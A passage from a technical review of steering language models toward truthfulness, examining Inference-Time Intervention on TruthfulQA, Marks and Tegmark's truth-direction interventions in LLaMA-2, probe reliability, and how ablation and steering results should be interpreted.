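The headline result is Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1%. The abstract calls this truthfulness, but it's the combined score. (Truthfulness alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%, so little depends on the difference here.)

ITI made all three models' written answers more truthful, but showing LLaMA-7B some example answers worked better. The examples probably showed the model what kind of answer scores well on TruthfulQA, since they can't have taught it the answers to the other questions. ITI's directions come from the same benchmark, so they may partly steer models towards that kind of answer too. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only for models that had not seen any of its questions, and suspected that examples in the prompt would make a model look more truthful than it is on real tasks.

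In this setup, ITI barely improved LLaMA-7B's score on the multiple-choice test, which checks whether the model gives a true reference answer a higher probability than the false ones. So the intervention changed what the model wrote far more than how it ranked the answers it was given.

### Can refusals explain the gains?

The prompt in these experiments instructs the model to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. A direction that made the model follow these instructions more closely would raise the truthfulness score without making the model better at telling true statements from false ones.

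Refusals can't explain Alpaca's gain in truthfulness, because only about 2% of its answers were uninformative under ITI. Uninformative answers could account for nearly half of LLaMA-7B's gain, since its truthfulness rose by 17.5 points and its informativeness fell by about 8. Vicuna's truthfulness rose by 33 points and its informativeness fell by 9.

The share of answers that are both true and informative rises in every model, even on the least favourable assumption about how much the two groups overlap. If 66.6% of Alpaca's answers are true and 97.7% are informative after the intervention, at least 66.6 + 97.7 − 100 = 64.3% must be both, up from at most 32.7% before it. The same calculation gives at least 37.7% for LLaMA-7B, up from at most 31.6%, and at least 72% for Vicuna, up from at most 55.6%.

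These figures depend on the judges, two GPT-3 models fine-tuned to classify answers as true or false and as informative or not. When Li and colleagues checked LLaMA-7B's answers themselves, without knowing which came from ITI, they found that the truth judge slightly overestimated truthfulness but didn't favour either the ITI answers or the others.

The answers listed in the paper's appendix show a less clear improvement. Of 22 answers to questions on superstitions, eight changed from false to true, and none changed from true to false. The answer about breaking a mirror changed from seven years of bad luck to "the pieces will break", which is a real improvement. But the eight also include the answer about stepping on cracks in the pavement, which changed from breaking your mother's back to "you may break your leg".

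When asked which cities get more rainfall than Seattle, the model at first named New York and Miami and gave figures for each. Under ITI, it gave only Seattle's rainfall. This counts as a change from false to true, even though the new answer names no rainier cities. A judge could easily rate it as informative because it contains a relevant fact, so the informativeness score may not reflect this kind of evasion.

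### Which direction works best

Li and colleagues compared four kinds of direction on LLaMA-7B and searched for the best strength for each. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text. A value of 0 means no change.

| Direction | Best α | True × informative | True | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
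| None | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

The probe is trained to separate true from false answers, so its weights do this better than other directions. But steering along them raised the score by only about 4 points, compared with 12 for the difference in means. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. The experiments on birth years showed a similar mismatch between how accurately a direction decodes and how much it affects the output.

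The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because α multiplies the standard deviation along each direction. If the heads' outputs vary more along the difference-in-means direction, the same α gives a larger push. But α was tuned separately for each direction, so if stronger pushes along the probe weights had worked better, the search should have found them.

The random directions are a weaker control because, at 20 standard deviations, they barely changed the model's predictions (a KL divergence of 0.02). They therefore don't test whether an equally disruptive push would also raise the score. Random disruption seems unlikely to produce more true and informative answers, though it might well produce more refusals.

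It's also hard to tell how much the results vary between runs. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.0495 for ITI's combined score over five runs. If that is a fraction, it equals about 5 percentage points, which is substantial next to ITI's 7.5-point lead over the probe weights. If it is already a percentage, as the table's heading suggests, the variation is negligible.

### Strength and side effects

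As the steering strength α increases, LLaMA-7B's combined score first rises and then falls. Truthfulness keeps improving for a while, but the answers become less informative and more of them are "I have no comment". Li and colleagues have no theory of the best strength, and suggest that users choose it based on how much they mind false answers compared with unhelpful ones.

ITI also makes the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. LLaMA-7B's cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, rose from 2.16 to 2.48, so the typical probability it assigned to that token fell by about 27% (e^−0.32 = 0.73). For Vicuna, which had the highest combined score, cross-entropy rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which roughly halved that probability.

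Selecting whole heads to steer limits the damage. Steering all 1,024 heads worked best at a much lower strength (α = 5), and the combined score was only 35.4%. Selecting individual coordinates by the size of their weights in a single large probe raised truthfulness to 55.3%, compared with 45.1% from selecting whole heads, but the combined score was 39.2% and cross-entropy rose to 4.01.

Steering may cause such damage because later layers receive activations unlike any they processed in training. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this as a hypothesis for why steering often fails. Another hypothesis it lists is that the right steering strength varies between inputs. If so, a strength that corrects one answer could be too weak to correct a second and strong enough to garble a third.

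*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a steering vector, including a difference-in-means vector, almost surely moves activations off the set that the model can produce naturally. This is a good reason not to treat steering as equivalent to a well-chosen prompt. But the theorem doesn't establish how far steered activations are from natural ones, so it doesn't imply that a steered model behaves strangely. The falling informativeness and rising cross-entropy are more direct evidence that ITI has drawbacks.

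### Does TruthfulQA measure truthfulness?

A high score on a truthfulness benchmark may not reflect truthfulness. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple set of rules could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the question. One rule is to pick the odd one out, because several wrong answers often paraphrase each other.

In response, the benchmark's creators released a version with just one correct and one incorrect answer per question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that nearly all models score higher on this version. Models that had been exploiting the extra options in the old version would more likely score lower, so past results are probably valid. The odd-one-out trick also requires a model to see all the options together, whereas the ITI experiments compared probabilities computed separately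 for each answer.

Another weakness of the new version is that correct answers can often be identified without seeing the question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer by six surface features, including length, hedging and number of negations. A logistic regression on these features alone distinguished correct from incorrect answers 68.9% of the time. Negation mattered most. According to the project page, 25% of true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

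TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, so the true answer is often "no" or "nothing happens", and the negation isn't simply a flaw in the data, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. But it makes ITI's results ambiguous. A direction fitted to these answers could make a model more truthful or more inclined to deny whatever the question suggests, and the results on TruthfulQA would look much the same either way. One of the improved answers in the ITI appendix, "There is no correlation between blood type and success as a CEO", fits both explanations. Questions whose true answer is a surprising "yes" would help to distinguish them.

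### The gap between knowing and telling

Li and colleagues compared how accurately a probe classifies answers from LLaMA-7B's activations with how often the model writes true answers. They report a gap of 40 percentage points and take it as a sign that information about truth is present in the middle layers but doesn't reach the output. Because shifting the activations with ITI makes the answers more truthful, they suggest that training on text gives the model "a world model of real-world truths" even when it states falsehoods.

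The size of the gap is uncertain. The best head's probe accuracy (83.3%) and the share of true answers (31.6%) differ by about 52 points, so the 40-point figure seems to come from a different pair of numbers.

A more serious problem is that the two accuracies measure different tasks. The probe labels existing answers, and since about 56% of the reference answers are false, it could reach 56% by labelling everything false. Writing an answer has no comparable baseline. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the model was given none. Finally, the choice of questions favours the probe, because Lin and colleagues discarded many that GPT-3 answered correctly but didn't filter out those that are easy for a probe to classify. LLaMA was trained on text similar to GPT-3's, so it probably repeats many of the same falsehoods.

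Surface cues may also explain part of the probe's accuracy. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on TruthfulQA using the internal representations of nine models and tested them on 131 new pairs of answers. In these pairs, the false answer had the negations, hedges and extra length typical of true ones, while the true answer was a bare positive statement. Five of the nine classifiers scored below 50%, and the one built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7%. On another 131 pairs, written without regard to these cues, all nine classifiers scored between 53% and 68%. These classifiers didn't use single attention heads, so the figures don't apply directly to ITI, but they are a strong reason to doubt that the probe's 83.3% accuracy reflects knowledge of facts.

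Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made a much fairer comparison. They asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 factual questions, such as who a person is married to, and collected up to 1,000 different answers to each. They then gave internal and external knowledge the same task, namely to rank correct answers above incorrect ones:

knowledge of a question = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

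The internal ranking came from a linear classifier on the activations. The external rankings came from the model's output probabilities, either for the answer itself or for the word "True" when the model was asked to check the answer. The internal ranking was better in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

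So models can contain usable information about truth that their output doesn't reflect, though some contain much less of it than the ITI figures suggest. The classifier still had an advantage, since it was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions. Gekhman and colleagues only read the activations, so they didn't test whether the models use this information when answering.

If anything, a large gap between what the activations encode and what the model writes is evidence against the model relying on these directions. If the activations clearly mark an answer as false and the model gives it anyway, the mark isn't determining its output. ITI's success would mean that later layers respond to a strong push along the directions, but not necessarily to the values that occur naturally.

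### What is sufficient, and where?

ITI shows that adding 48 directions at once, at a strength chosen for the purpose, is enough to make three early models give more truthful answers on TruthfulQA. It doesn't show that any one direction is enough, or that the directions are enough at their natural strength. Testing the latter would require patching in values from real true answers. And since ITI never removes anything, a gain can't show that the unmodified model needs these directions.

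In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used Alpaca to test whether the selected heads are where the model represents truth. They first applied ITI to the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and to 16 random heads, repeating the random choice 16 times. ITI worked much better on the selected heads and often had no noticeable effect on the random ones.

They then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the direction to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely, instead of taking it from average activations, and let the strength of the edit depend on the input. At the selected heads, this worked almost as well as fine-tuning attention weights throughout the model, but it often worked just as well at the random heads. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of the edits were as effective as the fine-tuning,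 and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit gives little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. This is right about location, but it doesn't make ITI's directions arbitrary. Training the edits on thousands of pairs of answers may have found any route from a head to the output that produces the right kind of text, much as DAS can find a dormant pathway. ITI doesn't optimise its directions for their effect on the output, and the choice of heads did matter with those directions. The experiment mainly shows that editing any of many places in the model is sufficient to change its answers, so there is no reason to think that any particular one is necessary.

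### Transfer to other questions

ITI also improved accuracy on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA, which suggests that it does more than teach a model TruthfulQA's style. Li and colleagues applied the same directions and settings to three other benchmarks without further tuning. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on the exam questions in MMLU.

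These results are useful because the questions weren't chosen to provoke misconceptions. But the tests only measured whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than wrong ones, so they don't show that it would write more correct answers. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, GPT-4 wrote one plausible false answer to pair with each correct one, so guessing would score 50%. On Natural Questions, the intervention raised the score from slightly below chance to slightly above it.

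### Re-tests on newer models

Later evaluations are hard to compare with the original scores, partly because the original judges no longer exist. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) attributes the difference between its reproduced ITI scores and the published ones to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-3.

The choice of judge can greatly affect the scores. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) had GPT-5.1 rate LLaMA2-7B-Chat's answers from 0 to 1. With ITI, the answers averaged 57.6% for truthfulness and only 27.8% for informativeness, and the paper describes the gains over the unsteered model as modest. The fine-tuned judges had rated more than 80% of each early model's answers as informative under ITI. GPT-5.1 is evidently a much stricter judge, though the steered models also differ.

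ITI can also make answers worse. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *REAL* that, on Llama and Qwen models, ITI often made the generated text unstable and sometimes led to unsupported claims and more hallucinations. They attribute this to ITI's linear probes, which they say identify the wrong heads. Their method instead ranks heads with a small neural network trained on each head's outputs, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct its top 48 heads hardly overlap with ITI's. Choosing heads this way improved on ITI's truthfulness results by an average of 20% in relative terms.

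*Steering When Necessary* (2025) criticises ITI for steering every answer with the same strength, which can make a correct answer wrong. The paper's method adjusts the strength during generation and leaves correct answers alone. It scored far higher than ITI on TruthfulQA.

In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) question the use of a single direction for every input. Li and colleagues had found earlier that a second direction, at right angles to the first, also predicts truth better than chance. For each attention head, IDEEA sorts the activations of true and false answers into clusters, pairs each false cluster with a true one, and stores the direction between them. During generation, it picks the stored direction that best fits the current activation. Across six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, this raised the combined TruthfulQA score by an average of 9.9% over the best fixed-direction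 method.

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that truth-related activations occupy several separate regions. They may be right, but one version of the method picks the direction that disturbs the current activation least, and less disturbance could improve the answers even if these activations occupied only one region. They also searched over strengths of 2, 4 and 6 standard deviations, far below the 15 that the original experiments used on LLaMA-7B.

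Newer methods seem to avoid much of the loss of informativeness. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses control theory to set the pushes and reports that this raised Llama-3-8B's combined score by about 17%, while more than 96% of its answers remained informative. The trade-off in the original experiments may therefore have come more from crude steering than from a basic conflict between truth and helpfulness.

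Most of these figures for ITI come from papers that propose a rival method, and their researchers have less reason to tune ITI carefully. Some of the unstable or unsupported answers might therefore be due to a poorly chosen strength. But a user who has to find a new strength for each model faces the same difficulty. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests ITI and three other steering methods at fixed settings, and requires them to simultaneously control the behaviour, preserve the model's other abilities and withstand changes to the input. It finds failures that often don't appear in ordinary evaluations on clean inputs.

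## Making a model treat false statements as true

The ITI results are hard to interpret because a change in style or more frequent refusals can make a model's answers to open questions more truthful. A simpler test is to show the model a finished statement, edit its activations, and check whether it judges the statement differently. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran this test on Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using short statements that are uncontroversially true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". The figures below come from the paper's 2024 revision.

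### Swapping Toronto for Chicago

Marks and Tegmark first looked for which activations affect whether the model labels a statement true or false. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements about cities, one labelled TRUE and the other FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the last statement true. They recorded the residual stream on the Toronto prompt and copied it into a run on the Chicago prompt, one layer and token at a time. After each copy, they measured the log-probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

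Three groups of activations had a large effect. The first is at the city's name and probably encodes which city it is. The second is at the end of the prompt and already contains the answer, since converting these activations directly into logits gives words like "true" and "TRUE". The third group lies between them, at the statement's last token and the full stop after it. The model has read the whole statement by then, so Marks and Tegmark suspected that it stores the statement's truth value there, much as Pythia stores sentiment at commas.

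This experiment swaps whole activations, 5,120 numbers at a time, so it does not test a direction. It also does not show that the full stop holds a truth value, since later layers might compute the answer from a stored link between Toronto and Canada. To test for a truth value, Marks and Tegmark had to change the activations at these tokens in a way unrelated to Toronto.

### Shifting statements along a truth direction

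The truth directions were fitted to LLaMA-2-13B's layer 15 activations at the full stop ending each statement. The statements were shown without labelled examples or a question, so nothing in the prompt called for "TRUE" or "FALSE" as the next word, and the directions are unlikely to represent only the model's upcoming answer.

They then scaled each direction to a natural length. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of true and false statements and p is the probe's output, they chose the length of θ so that

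p(μ⁻ + θ) = p(μ⁺).

Adding θ gives the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. For difference in means, θ is μ⁺ − μ⁻. For a probe with weights w of length 1, θ is w multiplied by w·(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

Marks and Tegmark added a direction θ to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, at every layer and token in the middle group. Subtracting θ moves true statements towards the false ones but does not remove the information along that direction. For true statements, *From Directions to Cones* (2025) instead removes the activations' component along the direction and checks whether the model's answer changes from "Yes" to "No".

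The edit adds θ, the average difference between true and false statements, at each edited layer, and the residual stream carries each addition forward to the next. A single addition is much smaller than ITI's push, which was roughly eleven times that difference, but the additions can accumulate. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used the same method and settings in LLaMA-2-13B and edited layers 8 to 14. Unless the model cancels some of the earlier additions, the activation has moved by seven times θ by the end of layer 14. The results therefore do not show that a total shift of θ is enough to change the model's verdict.

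### The normalized indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark scored each verdict by the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the gap between true and false statements that the shift closes. For false statements,

NIE = (score of shifted false statements − score of false statements) / (score of true statements − score of false statements).

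Suppose true statements score 0.6 on average, false ones −0.6, and shifted false ones 0.3. Then

NIE = (0.3 + 0.6) / (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.9/1.2 = 0.75.

An NIE of 0 means the shift had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels the shifted false statements true as confidently as it labels real true statements. The formula for shifting true statements is the same with the two classes swapped.

An NIE of 0.75 does not mean that 75% of the verdicts changed. In the example, a tie corresponds to an NIE of 0.5 because the two classes are equally far from zero. If true statements scored 0.9 and false ones −0.3, an NIE of 0.25 would bring the average false statement to a tie, but the average true statement would need an NIE of 0.75. The published table gives only NIEs, so it is unclear how many verdicts changed.

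### Results for two sizes of model

Each test statement gives an English meaning for a Spanish word ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'"). The directions came from statements on other topics, including cities and the sizes of numbers, so the experiment tests whether they work on a new topic. The table also includes contrast-consistent search (CCS), Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method.

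| Statements used to find the direction | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
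| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
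| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The best result in the 13B model comes from a direction fitted to statements about cities and their negations. Adding it to false translations closes 85% of the gap, and subtracting it from true ones closes 97%.

In this model, a direction's causal effect depends heavily on the method used to fit it, and decoding accuracy is again a poor guide to that effect. With directions fitted to city statements, the false-to-true NIE is 0.77 for difference in means but only 0.13 for logistic regression, even though the two probes classify the Spanish statements about equally well.

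The choice of method matters much less in the 70B model. Averaged over the four sets of true and false statements, the false-to-true NIE is 0.68 for difference in means and 0.58 for logistic regression. The true-to-false NIE is 0.97 for difference in means and 0.99 for logistic regression.

### Why difference in means works better in the smaller model

Marks and Tegmark give a geometric explanation. If the activations also encode a second feature, unrelated to truth, along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from that feature. The tilted direction classifies statements better, but it is no longer the direction along which the model represents truth.

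For example, suppose each activation has two numbers. False statements start at (−1, 0) and true ones at (1, 0), and a second feature, unrelated to truth, adds some multiple *s* of (0.6, 0.8). Logistic regression finds the direction (0.8, −0.6), because the component along it doesn't depend on *s*. That component is 0.8 for every true statement and −0.8 for every false one. Along the difference-in-means direction (1, 0), a false statement with *s* = 3 has a component of −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, so a probe using this direction would classify it as true.

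The ranking can reverse when the directions are used for steering. After scaling, the difference-in-means push is (2, 0), which moves each false statement to where it would be if it were true. The logistic regression push is 1.6 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.28, −0.96), which also changes the second feature. If later layers respond only to the first feature, this push has 64% of the effect of the difference-in-means push.

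But if later layers correct for the second feature in the same way as the probe, the two interventions work equally well. The geometric account therefore depends on an assumption about how the model uses its activations, which the experiment does not test directly.

The push from logistic regression is also shorter in the example (1.6 against 2). It is generally shorter because scaling multiplies its length by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Part of the gap between 0.77 and 0.13 could therefore reflect a weaker push. Schouten and colleagues gave all their pushes the same length and still found a smaller effect for logistic regression, so length is probably not the whole explanation. However, they measured the effect on a probe's output, not on the model's verdict.

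### A clue from the number comparisons

Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" training statements made the 13B probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but it cut the false-to-true NIE for difference in means from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

Their plots of the activations suggest a reason. In the 13B model, the direction from false to true "larger than" statements is roughly the opposite of the one for "smaller than" statements. The activations may mainly encode whether the first number is larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. Averaging over both kinds of statement largely cancels this feature. If the NIE falls when this feature is canceled, much of the original 0.71 must have come from something other than truth.

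The 70B model also fits this explanation. In that model, both kinds of statement separate along a common direction, so little should cancel, and the NIE hardly changes (0.67 against 0.66).

### Why is it easier to make true statements look false?

In the 70B model, every direction fitted to true and false statements has a larger effect when subtracted from true statements (0.89 to 1.03) than when added to false ones (0.54 to 0.81). One possible reason is that the model, like an AND gate, needs several signs of truth before it answers "TRUE", and the shift changes only one of them.

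The position of the edit could also matter. When Marks and Tegmark swapped whole activations in the 70B model, they found information about the whole statement at the full stop for city statements but not for Spanish translations. Evidence that a translation is wrong may therefore reach the answer from other tokens, which the push leaves unchanged.

Another possibility is that a large push disturbs the model, and that a disturbed model tends to answer "FALSE". Interventions along random directions would test this, but the table includes none. However, in the same model, the difference-in-means direction fitted to likely and unlikely text has the opposite asymmetry (0.68 for false statements and 0.27 for true ones), which is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards "FALSE".

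### Truth or likely text?

The rows for likely and unlikely text test specificity. LLaMA-13B generated passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token. These passages make no factual claims, so a direction that separates the two kinds should encode how expected the text is, not whether it is true.

Yet the difference-in-means direction from these texts has a false-to-true NIE of 0.70 in the 13B model, close to the 0.77 for city statements. Marks and Tegmark describe it as a surprisingly good baseline that is still weaker than the truth directions. That holds for the best truth directions, but in the 70B model its NIE of 0.68 is higher than those of three of the four found by difference in means.

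This is partly due to the test statements. Among the Spanish translations, truth correlates with the log-probability of the text at 0.95, because a model assigns much higher probability to the correct meaning of a word than to a random one. Probes trained on likely text classify these statements accurately, though they do worse than chance on some other datasets. Intervening along a direction for either property should therefore change the model's verdict in the same way.

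Negated translations would distinguish a truth direction from a likelihood direction. In statements like "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", truth and likelihood have a correlation of −0.89, because the true statements end in an unexpected word. Adding a likelihood direction to the model's activations on a false negated statement should therefore fail to make the model treat it as true, or even make the model more confident that it is false, while adding a truth direction should still work. Marks and Tegmark tested probes on such statements but reported interventions only on the unnegated ones.

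The best evidence that the interventions do not work through likelihood alone comes from the directions fitted to both city statements and their negations. Truth correlates positively with the likelihood of the text in the plain statements (0.85) and negatively in the negated ones (−0.63), so most of the likelihood component should cancel in the difference in means. Adding the negations raised the 13B model's NIEs from 0.77 to 0.85 and from 0.90 to 0.97, whereas it should have lowered them if the city direction had worked mainly through likelihood.

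### Levinstein and Herrmann's objection

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that truth probes may pick up any feature, not just likelihood, that happens to match truth in the training data. They trained small neural networks on the activations of LLaMA-30b to classify statements about topics such as animals and companies as true or false. At the three layers tested, these probes were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts, which were not among the training topics.

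Levinstein and Herrmann then inserted a negation into some of the scientific statements, and the probes' accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the lower scores suggest that the probes respond to something negation doesn't change, such as how closely "earth", "orbits" and "sun" are associated. Even after training on the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies, the probes scored only 53 to 60% on the negated scientific statements.

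These probes are more complex than a single direction, and Levinstein and Herrmann did not intervene on the model. Their results still explain why Marks and Tegmark included negated statements in their training data, which helped both the probes and the interventions.

Negation does not separate truth from every property correlated with it, though. "The city of Paris is not in Poland" is true, but it is also widely believed and easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark credit Levinstein and Herrmann with this concern and concede that they cannot use their simple statements to distinguish truth from being "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Shifting a statement along their direction may therefore make the model treat it as commonly believed rather than true. Popular misconceptions would be a better test because they are widely believed but false.

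### Does a shifted statement change what follows from it?

If a model really treats a false statement as true, it should not only put the label "TRUE" after that statement but also change how it treats other statements that depend on it. Schouten and colleagues tested this with pairs of statements in which a premise supports or contradicts a hypothesis.

In one experiment, researchers gave LLaMA-2-13B a premise labeled correct or incorrect, along with a hypothesis. For example, the premise "December is during the winter for New York" was paired with a hypothesis that New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in either December or June. The researchers edited the model's activations along a truthfulness direction at the premise's label and the full stop after it, but not at the hypothesis's tokens. They then used a probe along the same direction to measure the hypothesis's probability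 of being true.

When the prompt presented the premise as correct, pushing the premise's representation towards "false" lowered the probability of hypotheses that follow from the premise and raised the probability of those that contradict it. The largest change was about ten percentage points. Schouten and colleagues conclude that truth directions are part of how the model uses information from the context.

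For comparison, changing the label from "correct" to "incorrect" in the 7B model lowered the average probability of the supported hypotheses from 86% to 52% with a difference-in-means probe. If the label change has a similar effect in the 13B model, the push reproduces less than a third of it.

The same pattern could also appear if the edit merely weakened the premise's influence on the model. The average probability without any premise is about 50%, so weakening that influence would lower the high probabilities and raise the low ones. The logistic regression direction had a weaker effect at the same length, which is some evidence against this explanation, but random directions of that length would be a better control.

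The experiment shows that a change at one statement affects the truth-like signal at another, which the translation experiment could not show. However, it measured a probe's output, so it does not show that the model would answer the question differently.

Unrelated context also changes the output of truth probes. Schouten and colleagues placed premises from other examples, or premises with their letters replaced by random characters, before the hypotheses. In the 7B model, these changed the output of probes trained without premises by roughly 0.7 to 1.2 times as much as a relevant premise did. Training the probes with premises reduced the ratio to between 0.4 and 0.7. A statement's position along the supposed truth direction therefore reflects more than truth, and Schouten and colleagues think such probes do not justify attributing beliefs to a model.

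Context can also rotate the direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared truth vectors with and without context in four models. The two were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle ones. This matters for Marks and Tegmark's method because they fitted their directions to isolated statements but applied them in prompts that began with two labelled examples. Their large NIEs suggest that the directions still worked despite the change of context, but the same edit a few layers earlier might have had much less effect.

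### Plausibility and factual knowledge in newer models

The confusion between truth and likelihood closely resembles one between logical validity and plausibility. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even when the conclusion is absurd. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that adding a plausibility vector changes a model's judgments of validity, and that adding a validity vector changes its judgments of plausibility. The experiments covered models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families. In every model except Qwen3-4B, a vector from the other task had a steering power above 0.75 in at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, the figure was about 0.5.

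These effects are therefore not specific to one concept. The models may represent validity and plausibility along overlapping directions, as the paper's title implies. But the two vectors could also share a component that favours a positive answer, whatever the question. A vector that makes a model answer "TRUE" could contain such a component too.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a design that would help isolate such effects. It moves the representation of a statement's last token along a learned truth direction and estimates the average change in the model's outputs as a separate term, so that an effect common to all outputs does not count as evidence about truth. It also sets the size of each move in standard deviations, because a fixed size had very different effects for different probes.

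Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether truth directions affect factual recall in a newer Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They used 1,024 questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as two people's names. They added truth directions at layer 15 and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

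Fourteen directions, each specific to one dataset or kind of truth, raised this difference by an average of 0.05. A single direction fitted to all of them lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are tiny, since the first multiplies the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 1.05 and the second by about 0.93.

The gains also did little to correct errors, because they reached about 0.10 where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer but were minimal where it favoured the wrong one. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions adjust the model's confidence but do not reliably flip its answers. They suggest that general truth directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

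General truth directions may still have a useful causal effect despite this result. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression probes, which had steered LLaMA-2-13B very poorly. They also edited one layer, while Marks and Tegmark edited several. The tasks differed too, because judging a finished statement only requires the model to recognise whether it is true, whereas answering a question requires it to recall the fact, and a push towards "true" contains no information about which name is correct.

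## Removing truth directions, and whether truth lies along only one

Marks and Tegmark made LLaMA-2 models label true statements false by subtracting a truth direction. Subtraction replaces the value for "true" with the value for "false", so the models still receive a signal, and the result does not show that they need the direction. To test that, researchers have to remove the signal and check whether the models can still tell true statements from false ones.

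### What removal should do to the scores

Suppose a truth direction is the only route from a statement to the model's verdict. Removing it gives all statements the same value along the direction, so true and false statements end up with the same score. If T and F are the original average scores of true and false statements and S is the shared score after removal, the normalized indirect effects (NIEs) are

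- for false statements: (S − F) / (T − F);
- for true statements: (T − S) / (T − F).

These two NIEs add up to 1 whatever S is. If the removed value lies midway between the two groups and the score responds linearly, each NIE is 0.5. With a full swap, each NIE is 1 and the sum is 2. Marks and Tegmark's best direction in the 13B model had NIEs of 0.85 and 0.97, which add up to 1.82, so their edit behaved much like a swap.

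That result could hold even if removal did little. If a second route carried half of the signal, removing the first would give an NIE of only 0.25 for each group, while pushing along the first by twice the natural gap would still give 1. The repeated pushes at several layers may well have added up to a push of that size.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put removals and swaps on a single scale. They take a true statement and a matching false one. If a is the edited statement's value along a direction, a′ is its partner's, and m is the midpoint, then setting the value to v is a dose of

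λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

The dose is 1 when nothing is edited, 0 when the value no longer indicates the class, and −1 when the statement takes its partner's value.

Zero ablation can produce a dose far outside this range. In the earlier example, where true statements sit at 14 and false ones at 10, a true statement gets a dose of 2 × 12 / (10 − 14) = −6, far beyond a swap. A false statement gets +6, which makes it look even more false than before. Someone who checked only the true statement could mistake its strong "false" signal for missing information.

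Mean ablation has a milder version of this problem. The dataset average is neutral over many pairs but not for each pair, and in Ahmad and colleagues' data, doses reached a magnitude of 5.1 for pairs that differed little.

### Termination and recovery tests

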